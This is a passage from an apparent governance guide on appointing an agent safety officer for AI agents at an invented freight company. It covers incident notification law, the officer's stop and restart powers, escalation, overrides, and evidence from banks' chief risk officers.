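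Knight's case supports the reply. If the firm had dismissed the technician who missed the eighth server, it would still have had no second check on installations and no working limit. The SEC acted against the company, and its rule requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year, so responsibility fell on people who could have paid for better controls.

The reply is weaker when the person who created the conditions for an incident also controls the review. If the head of carrier accounts refused to pay for a second payment check and then chairs the review, the report may well blame "the process" instead of that refusal. Someone outside the owner's business unit should lead the review and name management decisions as plainly as technical faults. The company should also publish the list of overdue fixes internally. An owner who has left the same fix undone for six months has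 had fair notice, and holding that owner to account doesn't discourage anyone from reporting mistakes.

### Whom the company may have to tell

The company should first tell the carrier that received the money by mistake and the one still waiting for payment, because both can help limit the loss. Contracts often set deadlines for telling customers about lost data or interrupted service. The officer should list those deadlines in the register next to the agents that could trigger them, so that nobody has to search 200 contracts during an incident.

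Insurance policies commonly require prompt notice of an incident, and late notice can put a claim at risk. Some also require the insurer's consent before the company hires specialists or admits liability. The company should tell the supplier of the model, agent or hosting service on the same day, because the supplier may be able to recover data, preserve its logs and warn other customers with the same fault.

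In Europe, the company's most likely duty to notify regulators concerns personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines a breach to include accidental loss or destruction as well as theft, so deleting a bookings database that contains customers' names could count even if no outsider saw it. The company generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Weekends count, so notice of a breach confirmed on Friday evening is due by Monday evening. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A company that only handles the data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, but 72 hours is the safer deadline to plan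 for.

Every American state has its own breach law, and these mostly cover unauthorised access to sensitive personal data, such as identity or account numbers. They often wouldn't apply to a deletion, but they might apply to an email that sent such data to the wrong customer.

Laws written specifically for AI reach fewer deployers than their publicity suggests.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would it cover the freight company? |
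|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that ranks job applicants |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; the duty falls on frontier developers |
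| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | No; the duty falls on large frontier developers |

The definitions and the European and Californian deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law, with its 72-hour deadline, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

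Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system normally reports serious incidents, but a deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a company with such a system should ask its lawyers which date now applies. None of the three invented agents would normally be high-risk, and the payment agent's $2,000 mistake would not be a serious incident under the Act. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out near misses.

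A first notice should give the time, the known effects, what the company has stopped and when it will next report. It should not give a cause unless somebody has checked the logs. TV4 first said that a technical breakdown had delayed the show, and five days later it did not need to correct that statement.

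## Authority, independence and escalation

An order to stop an agent works only if the safety officer has the authority to give it and can keep it in force when a manager wants the agent running again. The company therefore has to decide in advance what the officer may do alone, who can overrule the officer, and what happens when the officer can't be reached.

### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

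The table lists the powers the invented freight company could give its officer. The chief operating officer (COO) hears appeals, unless the agent belongs to the COO's own staff, in which case the chief executive hears them.

| Power | Case for it | Cost | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See every register entry, log and incident record | Owners may leave out what matters | The logs hold customers' data and staff mail, so the officer's login becomes a target for attackers | The chief executive |
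| Advise | Decisions stay with the people who know the business | Owners can ignore the advice | The agent's owner |
| Demand a written answer by a set date | A warning can't go unanswered without anyone noticing | Owners spend time on replies | The COO can extend the date |
| Set conditions, such as a lower payment limit | The agent keeps working at less risk | Staff take over whatever the agent may no longer do | The COO, on appeal |
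| Refuse approval | An agent is easiest to stop before anyone depends on it | Delay; owners may run agents in secret | The COO, on appeal |
| Suspend one agent | A loss ends within minutes | Staff do the work by hand | The officer, after requalification; the COO, on appeal |
| Stop the fleet | A fault may affect agents that nobody has identified yet | Bookings slow down or stop | The chief executive |

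The officer needs the first power to use the others well. Its login should be read-only, and someone else should check how the officer uses it.

Requiring an answer makes the officer's advice much more effective and adds little burden. Suppose the officer asks why the coding agent still has write access to 26 systems that it hasn't written to in three months. The agent's owner can ignore the question if the officer can only advise, but if access ends after ten working days without an answer, the owner has to justify keeping it.

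The officer also needs the power to suspend agents that move money. If a faulty payment agent is capped at 60 payments an hour, it could still send out $120,000 in the hour it takes to get its owner out of a meeting.

The more a stop costs, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Stopping the payment agent for an hour makes sense if the chance of a serious fault is above about one in 600. Suppose stopping the whole fleet costs $30,000 an hour, and a fault affecting all of it would cost $150,000 an hour. A fleet stop then makes sense only if the chance of such a fault is above 20%. If the evidence is weaker, the officer should stop the agents most likely to share the fault, such as the forty on one model, and keep investigating.

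### How four existing jobs get their authority

American transport rules give one employee the power to remove people from safety-sensitive duties immediately, but only in narrow circumstances. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.3* defines this person, the designated employer representative, as an employee acting with the employer's authority. *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.23* requires the employer to remove a driver on the first report of a verified positive drug test, without waiting for the written report or the test of a second sample.

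The representative has almost no discretion in such a case, which also protects them from pressure. A manager who is short of drivers can't argue about the decision because the rule already determines the outcome. The freight company's list of grave harms protects its officer in the same way, since a payment to the wrong carrier leads to a suspension no matter who owns the agent.

An outside contractor can't hold this role. The U.S. Department of Transportation also rejects a "DER-for-hire", one person who serves several companies under contract. A freight company has good reason to copy this rule. A supplier that earns money whenever its agent runs should be able to stop the agent, but it shouldn't be the only one who can.

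Site reliability engineers get their authority from an agreement that developers accept before anything goes wrong. If they disagree about the error budget or its consequences, Thurgood's sample policy sends the dispute to the chief technology officer. That would be a poor choice at the freight company, where the chief technology officer's own staff run the coding agent. The engineers' power is also limited, because a release freeze blocks changes to a service but leaves it running. An agent safety officer may have to stop the agents' work.

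The Federal Reserve's guidance is that people who challenge a bank's models need "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", but each bank has to work out how to provide this. The guidance doesn't give reviewers a veto. The Federal Reserve does warn about conflicts of interest between the reporting lines of those who build models and those who validate them. Internal auditors separately judge whether the whole process is rigorous, without repeating the reviews. The freight company's auditors could examine the officer's refusals, stops and lifted suspensions in the same way.

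A data protection officer, who advises on and monitors a company's handling of personal data, has the most independence of the four. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to involve the officer early and provide enough resources. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

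The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly, to cover any decision that ends a data protection officer's duties and leaves the officer at a disadvantage, according to CMS's *CJEU issues landmark ruling on DPO dismissals and conflicts of interest*. But JD Supra's *CJEU rules on dismissal of DPOs* explains that a company must still be able to dismiss an officer who can no longer do the work. The officer may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. Mondaq's *DPOs dismissal conflicts of interest under the EU GDPR* describes the case that raised this question, in which the officer also chaired the company's works council. An agent safety officer who owned some of the agents would have a more obvious conflict.

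Despite this protection, a data protection officer can't order the company to stop, and management can go ahead against the officer's advice. The transport representative, by contrast, can remove a driver at once, but the role's definition includes no protection from dismissal.

An agent safety officer needs some of each, and the company has to write both into its policies and the officer's contract. For example, the contract could let only the board's audit committee dismiss the officer or cut the officer's pay, and require the committee to record its reasons. The committee should still be able to dismiss an officer who does the job badly, including one who keeps stopping agents without good cause.

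### What Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires

European law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, will soon require the deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The duty applies to each system separately, so a company doesn't need one officer for its whole fleet, and it can organise the oversight as it likes. At the freight company, the duty would cover a system that ranks job applicants but normally none of the three example agents.

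The article doesn't define "authority", but another of its duties suggests a minimum. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions for use, it must suspend the system and, without undue delay, inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Somebody therefore has to be able to suspend it. If the overseer can only report the risk, the company's compliance depends on how quickly a manager responds.

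IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart doesn't show whether the person named on it can switch the system off. Better evidence would be the log of a drill in which the overseer suspended the system, along with a training record and the name of a deputy.

The EU amended the Act this year to postpone these duties, as the Commission had proposed. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

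- December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as the one that ranks applicants;
- August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. It attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the wording of Article 26 did not change.

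Every deployer, including the freight company if it operates in the EU, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, it doesn't have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

A deployer can also accidentally take on a provider's heavier duties under Article 25 if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the personnel department began using the email assistant to rank applicants, the company might become the provider of a high-risk system. The officer therefore needs a say in how existing agents are used, as well as in which new ones are deployed.

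### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

At the invented company, anyone may stop an agent, but only named people may restart one, because a mistaken restart can cost far more than a mistaken stop. Stopping the payment agent for an hour without good reason costs about $20 in clerks' time. Restarting it while it is faulty could send $120,000 to the wrong carriers in an hour if it ran at its cap.

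| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Stop one agent | Any employee |
| Stop a group of agents | The responder on duty, the officer or the deputy |
| Stop the fleet | The officer, the deputy or the chief executive |
| Restart after a false alarm | The responder on duty, once the logs show no fault |
| Restart after a real fault | The officer or the deputy, after requalification |
| Restart the fleet | The officer, in stages, with the COO's agreement |

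If each of the 2,000 people who can stop agents did so by mistake once every five years, there would be 400 mistaken stops a year, or about eight a week. If responders took 20 minutes to check and restart the agents after each one, they would spend 133 hours a year on this. The company can handle that, and it can reduce the number of mistaken stops by requiring people to type a reason before a stop takes effect. As with reports of near misses, it shouldn't punish honest mistakes.

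An attacker who stole a dispatcher's password could also abuse the rule by stopping an agent to disrupt the company. An ordinary employee should therefore be able to stop only one agent at a time, and several stops from one login within an hour should alert the responder.

Restarting an agent should take more than one person. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes separating the powers to decide on, issue and enforce an authorisation. The paper presents this as a design and reports no empirical results, but it is easy to apply. At the freight company, the officer would approve the payment agent's return, an administrator would issue a new key, and software would reject any payment order without a valid key. A manager who wanted the agent back early would have to persuade two people, neither of whom would report to that manager.

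The transport rules also leave the decision about a driver's return to the employer. Under the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.305* (2000), the substance abuse professional generally must not declare the driver fit for duty. An agent that passes requalification, like a driver who passes the test, has no right to return. The officer may know of a reason to keep it out of service, such as that the agent's owner is about to change the prompt again or that staff have found a better way to do the work.

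### An escalation ladder

An escalation ladder sets out who must act, how quickly, and who takes over if they don't. The invented company's ladder covers incidents and disagreements.

| Trigger | Who acts | Time limit | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent seems to be doing harm | Whoever notices stops it and calls the duty phone | Immediately | Automatic limits still apply |
| Any stop or urgent alert | The responder on duty confirms the problem, sets its severity and widens the stop if necessary | 5 minutes | The secondary responder |
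| A severity level 1 incident | The officer decides whether to stop more agents | 15 minutes | The deputy, for another 15 minutes; then the responder has the officer's powers |
| A fleet stop, or bookings have stopped | The COO moves staff to manual work | 30 minutes | The chief executive |
| An owner disputes a condition, refusal or suspension | The COO decides | One working day, or four hours if the delay is costly | The chief executive |
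| An executive overrules the officer on a high-tier agent | The chair of the audit committee receives the record | Next working day | The officer can take it to the full board |

The stricter state stays in force until someone makes a decision. An owner who appeals a suspension can't run the agent during the appeal, and a stop order doesn't lapse if an executive fails to confirm it. Otherwise, an agent could start running again without anyone deciding that it should.

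The deputy is essential because nobody can be available all the time. According to J. J. Keller's *What is the designated employer representative's (DER's) role*, employers' representatives must be available around the clock to the people who collect drug test samples. The transport rules let an employer appoint several people to share that work. Suppose the freight company's officer and deputy can each be reached within 15 minutes 90% of the time. If their absences are independent, both will be unreachable 1% of the time, or about seven hours every four weeks. The figure could be higher because they may attend the same conference or take the same flight. The ladder therefore gives the officer's powers to the responder after half an hour, and the responder needs to practise using them.

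Slow problems need an escalation ladder as well. In the policy that Tipton and Bramley describe, engineers turn to executives only when the 90-day error budget is gone. In their example of a slow fault, that happens on day 60. A payment fault that misdirects $5,700 a day would have misdirected $342,000 by then. The freight company should therefore also escalate according to how much money has been misdirected. If the COO must be told of any fault that has misdirected more than $50,000, this one would reach the COO on its ninth day, provided somebody has noticed it.

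### A dispute at month end

Two working days before the end of the month, the invented company's payment agent pays the wrong carrier, and the officer suspends it. The cause is a change to the booking search, which had started returning shipments with similar numbers. The agent's owner reverses the change. The agent now handles the failed invoice correctly, but the reviewer needs three more days to finish requalifying the agent.

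The head of finance wants the agent back immediately. Payments double to 572 a day at month end, and making them by hand takes 19 hours of clerks' time, or about $950 a day. The head of finance puts the real cost at $2,000, because the same clerks are closing the month's accounts. Some carriers may also refuse the next load if they are paid late.

The officer asks what an early return could cost. The reviewer guesses there is a 5% chance that a fault remains. A fault affecting a tenth of the payments would misdirect about $114,000 a day, and the company might recover half. The expected loss is about $2,900 a day, which is more than the $2,000 the agent would save. But if the chance of a remaining fault is 3%, the expected loss is only $1,700 and the head of finance is right. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so the calculation can't settle the argument.

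Returning the agent to limited duties suits both sides better. The agent matches invoices to bookings and prepares the payment orders, but its bank key stays cancelled and clerks send each order themselves. If that takes one minute per payment instead of two, the work falls to about nine and a half hours a day. Hurried clerks will miss some errors, so the company also adds a few lines of ordinary code, which a tester can check in an hour, to reject any order whose carrier doesn't match the booking.

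This resembles the Federal Reserve's exception that lets a bank use a model it urgently needs before validation is complete. That exception suits an emergency better than a date that recurs every month. After this dispute and before the next month end, the company should train two more clerks to make payments by hand.

Suppose the head of finance rejects the compromise and appeals. The COO has four hours to decide, and the agent stays off in the meantime. The transport rules would not let an executive put a driver back on the road early. Under official guidance reproduced by Intoximeters, which sells alcohol testing equipment, even an arbitrator who rules in the driver's favour can't do so, and the employer may then have to pay a driver who isn't allowed to drive.

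The freight company can adopt a milder version of this rule by listing a few conditions that no executive may waive. Someone must have found and fixed the cause, a responder must be ready to stop the agent, and the payment limit and the block on duplicate payments must have passed their tests. The COO may postpone the other tests. In this case the company has met all the listed conditions, so the COO may overrule the officer.

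### Overrides and their written record

An override is an executive's decision to run an agent over the officer's objection. At the invented company, it takes effect only after the executive signs a record like this one.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The head of finance asks for the payment agent's return before requalification |
| Officer's objection | The reviewer has run 40 of the 300 saved invoices; a related fault could remain |
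| What would remove the objection | The other 260 invoices run without a payment to the wrong carrier |
| Decision and reason | The COO allows the return, because late payments could cost the company carriers |
| Limits | $1,000 per payment; staff approve larger ones; orders wait until 4 p.m. |
| Expiry | 48 hours, after which the agent stops unless it has requalified |
| Who answers for losses | The COO |

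A stop order can start with a phone call and the paperwork can follow. At the cap of 60 payments an hour, a faulty payment agent sends out $2,000 a minute, so nobody should delay a stop to fill in a form. Similarly, under the rule in eCFR, an American railroad may remove an employee from service on verbal notice if it gives written reasons as soon as possible, and an employee who disputes the removal can have a hearing. For an override, the record should come first, because waiting ten minutes to restart a healthy agent costs about $3.

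The audit committee can also use the record later to check whether any carrier really threatened to leave and whether the remaining tests found a fault. A good outcome from a single override is weak evidence that the override was wise, since the reviewer had estimated a 95% chance that no fault remained. But if the same executive has used the same month-end argument four times, the overrides are hiding a staffing problem.

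### When several people contributed to the fault

The wrong payment may have had more than one cause. Suppose the review finds that the model picked the wrong one of two similar shipments. A developer had added a line to the prompt telling the agent not to bother staff with small discrepancies. The IT team had changed the booking search, and the head of carrier accounts had dropped a second check to save time. Each of these people can reasonably point to the other causes.

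In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that the usual responsibility charts can't resolve such cases, because they assign people to components and the failure arises between components. The company can make the problem easier by asking separately who stops the agent, who repairs each part, and who answers for the payment. The responder stops the agent without waiting to learn whose fault it is. The developer then removes the line from the prompt, the IT team repairs the search, and the owner restores the second check. Nobody at the company can repair the model, so the owner also adds the code that compares carriers. The agent's owner answers for the payment as a whole.

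Owners may fairly object to answering for a search tool that another team controls unless they get some power in return. The IT team should have to tell the owner before it changes a tool that the agent uses, and the owner should be able to keep the agent off until it has passed its tests with the new version.

Outsiders can hold a company responsible without knowing which team was at fault. Iyer cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

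Iyer also describes an "authority gap", in which an alarm goes off but nobody has the right to undo the change that caused it. At the freight company, the responder may see at 2 a.m. that the new search is causing wrong payments but lack permission to restore the old one. The register should therefore list who can reverse a change to each tool at any hour.

Reversing the change may leave other records wrong. If the cash forecast has already used the wrong payments, restoring the search won't correct the forecast. Each agent's owner should have a list of the systems that use its output, and the officer should name one person to correct the records in those systems after an incident.

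Iyer's evidence for all this is a model of how three kinds of team would cope with a set of invented failures. A failure has low coverage if the team would struggle to detect, contain and escalate it. Teams built around agents had five such failures, while ordinary software teams and mixed teams had none. Giving the unowned areas an owner removed all five. But the lack of owners in agent-based teams is an assumption of the model, so the result largely follows from it. Three engineering managers found most of the framework recognisable, which is modest support. Naming an owner is easy enough that a company needn't wait for better evidence.

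### The officer's personal liability

The officer may worry about being sued or losing the job after an accident. The nearest comparison is the data protection officer. ODO 24's *GDPR questions and answers*, from a Polish consultancy, reports that legal commentators generally think a company may not penalise these officers for performing their duties properly, but that an officer who fails to perform them may be liable, for example under labour law. An agent safety officer faces the same risk of liability but has no such protection unless the contract provides it. Because the details depend on local law, the officer should ask the company for a written list of powers, a promise to cover legal costs for work done in good faith, and inclusion in the insurance that protects its directors before accepting the job.

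The officer should also refuse to certify anything that nobody has checked. No officer could support a claim that all agents are safe, but the records can prove or disprove a claim that all 25 high-tier agents passed their saved tests in November.

A written objection protects the officer if an executive overrides it and an accident follows, so the officer may be tempted to object to every launch. If that happens, executives will soon stop reading the objections. The officer therefore has to state in the override record what would remove the objection. An officer who can't do this probably has a general worry about agents, which belongs in a discussion of policy.

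### Blame without power, and stopping too much

Knight Capital's staff could see the unwanted trades but had no procedure for stopping them, which is roughly the position Gaube and colleagues warn about. An officer who gets the blame but has no power will tend to write memos to protect themselves, and capable people will avoid the job.

The officer's incentives can create the opposite danger, that of stopping agents too readily. If the company blames the officer for every accident and never for a delay, stopping is always safer for the officer, even when it is worse for the company. American transport regulators restrict employers to guard against this danger. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21* bars employers from taking drivers off the road because of a positive laboratory drug test until a doctor has checked for an innocent medical explanation, unless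 the regulator grants a waiver. An employer with a waiver must keep paying the driver, treat everyone in the same kind of job alike, and normally end the removal within five days. The restriction is narrow, and J. J. Keller explains that an employer needs no waiver for a policy of removing drivers after an accident or on reasonable suspicion.

An agent has no wages or reputation to lose, so the company can suspend it on an unverified alert. But the suspension still hurts the carriers waiting for their money and the clerks working late, and two of the waiver's conditions would help them. One is the time limit. Every suspension should have a deadline for reporting its cause, because otherwise an agent can stay off for months while each team waits for another to investigate.

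An employer that wants a waiver must also show how many of its positive laboratory results over the past two years the doctor later confirmed. The freight company can similarly track how many of its stop orders were justified and what they cost. Suppose the officer suspends single agents 30 times in a year, and only six of those suspensions involve a real fault. If the 24 unnecessary suspensions cost $400 each and the six justified ones each prevent a $20,000 loss, the officer saves the company about $110,000 despite being wrong four times out of five. Two unnecessary fleet stops of two hours each would cost $120,000, which is more than the suspensions saved.

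For single agents, the greater danger is that the officer will be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent, so the officer should be free to stop an agent on suspicion. For the whole fleet, stopping too much can easily cost more than it saves, so an officer who stops the fleet should have to explain the evidence to the chief executive within the hour. This judgement rests on the costs assumed for the invented company, on rules from other industries and on individual failures such as Knight's. Neither the transport rules nor the bank guidance compares companies whose officers could stop work with companies whose officers could only advise. A company should therefore review the officer's powers after the first year, when it will have its own record of stops, appeals and overrides.

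## Who should hold the job, and how it changes with company size

A company can hire an agent safety officer, add the job to an existing executive's duties, or leave each agent to its owner with nobody in charge of the whole fleet. The choice determines how much time goes to the work, and whether the person doing it also gains from launching agents quickly.

### Who does the work now

The best recent figures come from a survey by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives. They surveyed chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who defend companies' computer systems. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 514 CISOs answered questions about AI, including which executive was accountable for AI governance. That job is broader than keeping agents safe.

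| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | Chief information officer accountable | Dedicated head of AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | 9% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI is most often accountable (22%). Across company sizes, 15% to 19% of CISOs say no single executive is accountable.

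A head of AI security is the closest role in the survey to an agent safety officer. Of the largest companies, 65% have one, but 47% combine the role with another job, leaving 18% with a dedicated head. That 18% is only about 13 companies, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 28%. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives totals of 9% and 6% for the two groups of smaller companies. Those totals seem to leave out combined roles, since Hinton reports that another 38% of the smallest companies have a combined role. Some heads of AI security may deal only with attacks, not with mistakes that no attacker caused.

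Executives who lead the adoption of AI are probably more common. *What the CAIO wave signals for UK companies yet to follow suit* (Hayer, 2026) reports that nearly half of Britain's biggest companies have appointed dedicated AI leaders. A chief AI officer who has to promote agents and also judge their safety has a conflict of interest, as a sales manager would if they also approved customers' credit.

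A third of office workers in a 2025 survey by the software company Asana didn't know whom to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*.

Naming someone to the job may raise executives' confidence without reducing the risk. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, describes another IANS survey, of 113 CISOs, in which clear ownership of AI governance was associated with more confidence about managing AI risk over the next two years. Yet IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% of CISOs haven't tested their AI systems at all.

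Banks are advertising for parts of this job. JPMorganChase's *Agentic AI Governance Director* would set risk tiers, levels of oversight and escalation thresholds for agents, and would also be expected to speed up deployment by "reducing governance cycle times". A reviewer judged on speed has a reason to ask fewer questions, though a quicker review isn't necessarily worse. Citi's *Artificial Intelligence Risk and Control Controls Officer* (2026) covers agents as part of a wider job that includes coordinating internal audits. A third advertisement, on Workopolis, is for a director in an internal audit group who would keep an inventory of agents and set limits on their autonomy.

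### Three companies' arrangements

Kell (2026), in *AI agents are going rogue*, describes how three technology companies divide the work.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, centralised control of its AI agents. In August 2026 it launched MyAgent, a single platform for all the models, agents and company data it authorises. About 90,000 employees have access. Thimaya Subaiya, the executive in charge of operations, won't authorise agents sold by other companies. Employees may build their own, but a central team has to approve them. The team had approved about 700 by September.

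Workday, a business software company, keeps a central record of its agents' identities but expects the teams that use the agents to take responsibility for them. Its chief technology officer, Gabe Monroy, argues that security and compliance concern every employee. Workday sells its record system, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this approach.

Intuit, which makes financial software, put its controls into the system that AI requests from its employees and products pass through. The system tracks every request and records every response. Its engineers planned for security, risk and fraud in their first sketch of the system because they thought doing so later would be hard.

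All three companies have a central view of their agents, though Workday leaves more of the responsibility to teams. None has published figures on whether its arrangement reduces breaches. They also employ many more software engineers than a freight company could, and Cisco's ban on outside agents would leave the invented company with almost no agents.

### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for a dedicated officer is that nobody else will put the work first. Agents work across departments, and an executive with another job will neglect them whenever that job gets busy. The Datatech Times' *OpenMatter Network calls for new Chief Agentic Governance Officer role* (2026) reports a proposal to make this a top executive post before agents become embedded in a company's finances. OpenMatter Network is building a "trust layer" for AI agents, so it would benefit if companies hired officers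 to buy such products.

Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture makes a more modest argument in Alspach (2026), *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*. Whelan wants one executive, who may have other duties, to raise the risks of AI while colleagues are still discussing its benefits, and admits that this person may face an "uphill battle". Accenture advises companies on such matters, but the point about timing is sound, because an agent's permissions are much easier to change before its owner has promised the savings to the board.

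The CISO already has much of what the job needs, including control of credentials, logs and people on call at night. Spencer Thompson, chief executive of the vendor Origin, argues in SC Media's *Your CISO is becoming a safety architect* that agents fail "like industrial accidents" and that CISOs must learn to prevent harm nobody intended. BCG's *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization* favours a CISO who sets the rules for cybersecurity and holds other managers to them. Both companies sell to CISOs. Thompson's argument also shows the weakness of giving the CISO the job. Security teams have trained to catch intruders, so an agent that pays an unjustified waiting charge with a valid credential looks normal to them.

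A risk or compliance department offers independence because its staff don't build agents, are used to giving managers unwelcome news, and already report to the board. They fit the Federal Reserve's idea of effective challenge well, provided they have the expertise, but many would need an engineer's help to discover that a payment limit exists only in a prompt. They may also review documents when they should be testing software, as Knight Capital's compliance department did.

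A central platform team can make safe behaviour automatic. If every agent has to use the same gateway to reach the bank, the team can log, limit or stop all of them without relying on 60 managers to follow instructions. IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), a paper sponsored by Microsoft, argues that the spread of agents calls for operational controls. In IDC's survey of 894 organisations, 58% had a central AI team working with business units or functions, while 13% didn't coordinate their AI work. But a platform team usually succeeds by getting people to use its platform, and it would be checking its own work.

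Without a central officer, each agent's owner oversees it, and the owner knows the task best. For example, the head of carrier accounts can tell a fair waiting charge from a false one and can act without asking another department. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive quoted by ITPro, expects every worker to become an "agent boss" who builds and manages agents. Microsoft sells tools for this work, so it benefits whether companies manage agents centrally or locally.

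Leaving safety to the agents' owners still takes staff time. If the invented company's 300 agents have 60 owners, and each owner spends an hour a week on safety, that takes 2,880 hours over 48 working weeks, or 1.6 full-time jobs. The owners can also miss a shared fault. Suppose a model update causes one near miss for each of eight owners in the same month. Each owner sees only one near miss, which is below the threshold of three for restricting an agent, and nobody knows the total.

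*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems at LVMH, a luxury group with more than 50 largely independent businesses. Stanford researchers and LVMH staff interviewed employees and read documents about AI systems developed in-house. High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and a business could deal with an incident without telling the others. Under the framework they propose, the centre sets minimum standards and provides shared tools, while each business monitors its own systems and reports incidents. They haven't tested whether it works better than the alternatives.

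The table compares the five arrangements for a company like the invented one.

| Arrangement | Conflict of interest | Technical knowledge | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated officer | Low, unless the officer's pay depends on launches | Depends on one hire | Quick to stop agents; approvals may queue | A salary, plus reviewers |
| CISO | Moderate; security runs agents too | Strong on access and logs, weaker on business errors | Fast, with people already on call | Low at first; a deputy later |
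| Risk or compliance | Low | Often weak on software | Slow if it works through committees | Moderate |
| Platform team | High; it checks what it builds | Strongest | Fastest | High to build, then low for each agent |
| Owners alone | Highest | Strong on the task, uneven on agents | Fast for one agent, slow for a shared fault | Hidden in managers' time |

A company can also combine these arrangements. The invented company would do best with a platform team that builds the limits, owners who answer for results, and a small independent office that can overrule both. If it can't afford a separate officer, the CISO is the next best choice, but someone outside the security team should review the agents that team runs.

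### What chief risk officers did for banks

Banks have had central risk officers long enough for researchers to compare results. The evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement is about cause and effect.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The score also reflected the experience of the directors who oversaw risk and how often they met.

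Banks with high scores in 2006 had fewer bad loans during the financial crisis and less exposure to risky mortgage securities. From 2000 to 2008, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score was associated with a 0.62-standard-deviation fall in its tail risk the next year. Tail risk is how badly the bank's shares did on the stock market's worst days.

A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant difference in caution between banks. They also used older data on each bank because its past risk may have affected its choice of controls. But a new chief executive who made a bank more cautious could change both its score and its risk, and these methods might not fully separate the two.

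A study by Kim Pernell and colleagues, described by the University of Toronto, found the opposite among the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The researchers suggest that risk officers favoured the new contracts because they had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given risk. They also suggest that other managers relaxed because risk now seemed to be someone else's job, an effect that Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, calls "organizational licensing".

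Causation is uncertain in this study too, because a bank planning to trade more derivatives might appoint a risk officer for that reason. Pernell also notes that many Canadian banks appointed risk officers and got into far less trouble.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used data on 94 banks to compare the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. Risk fell generally after the law passed, but the new committees made no difference, and there was weak evidence that the new risk officers increased risk.

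The researchers later extended the data to 2018. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) gives their results from 120 versions of the calculation. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not clearly different in the other 83%. They also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, but too few banks were close to $50 billion to test risk officers this way, so the finding is firmer for committees than for officers.

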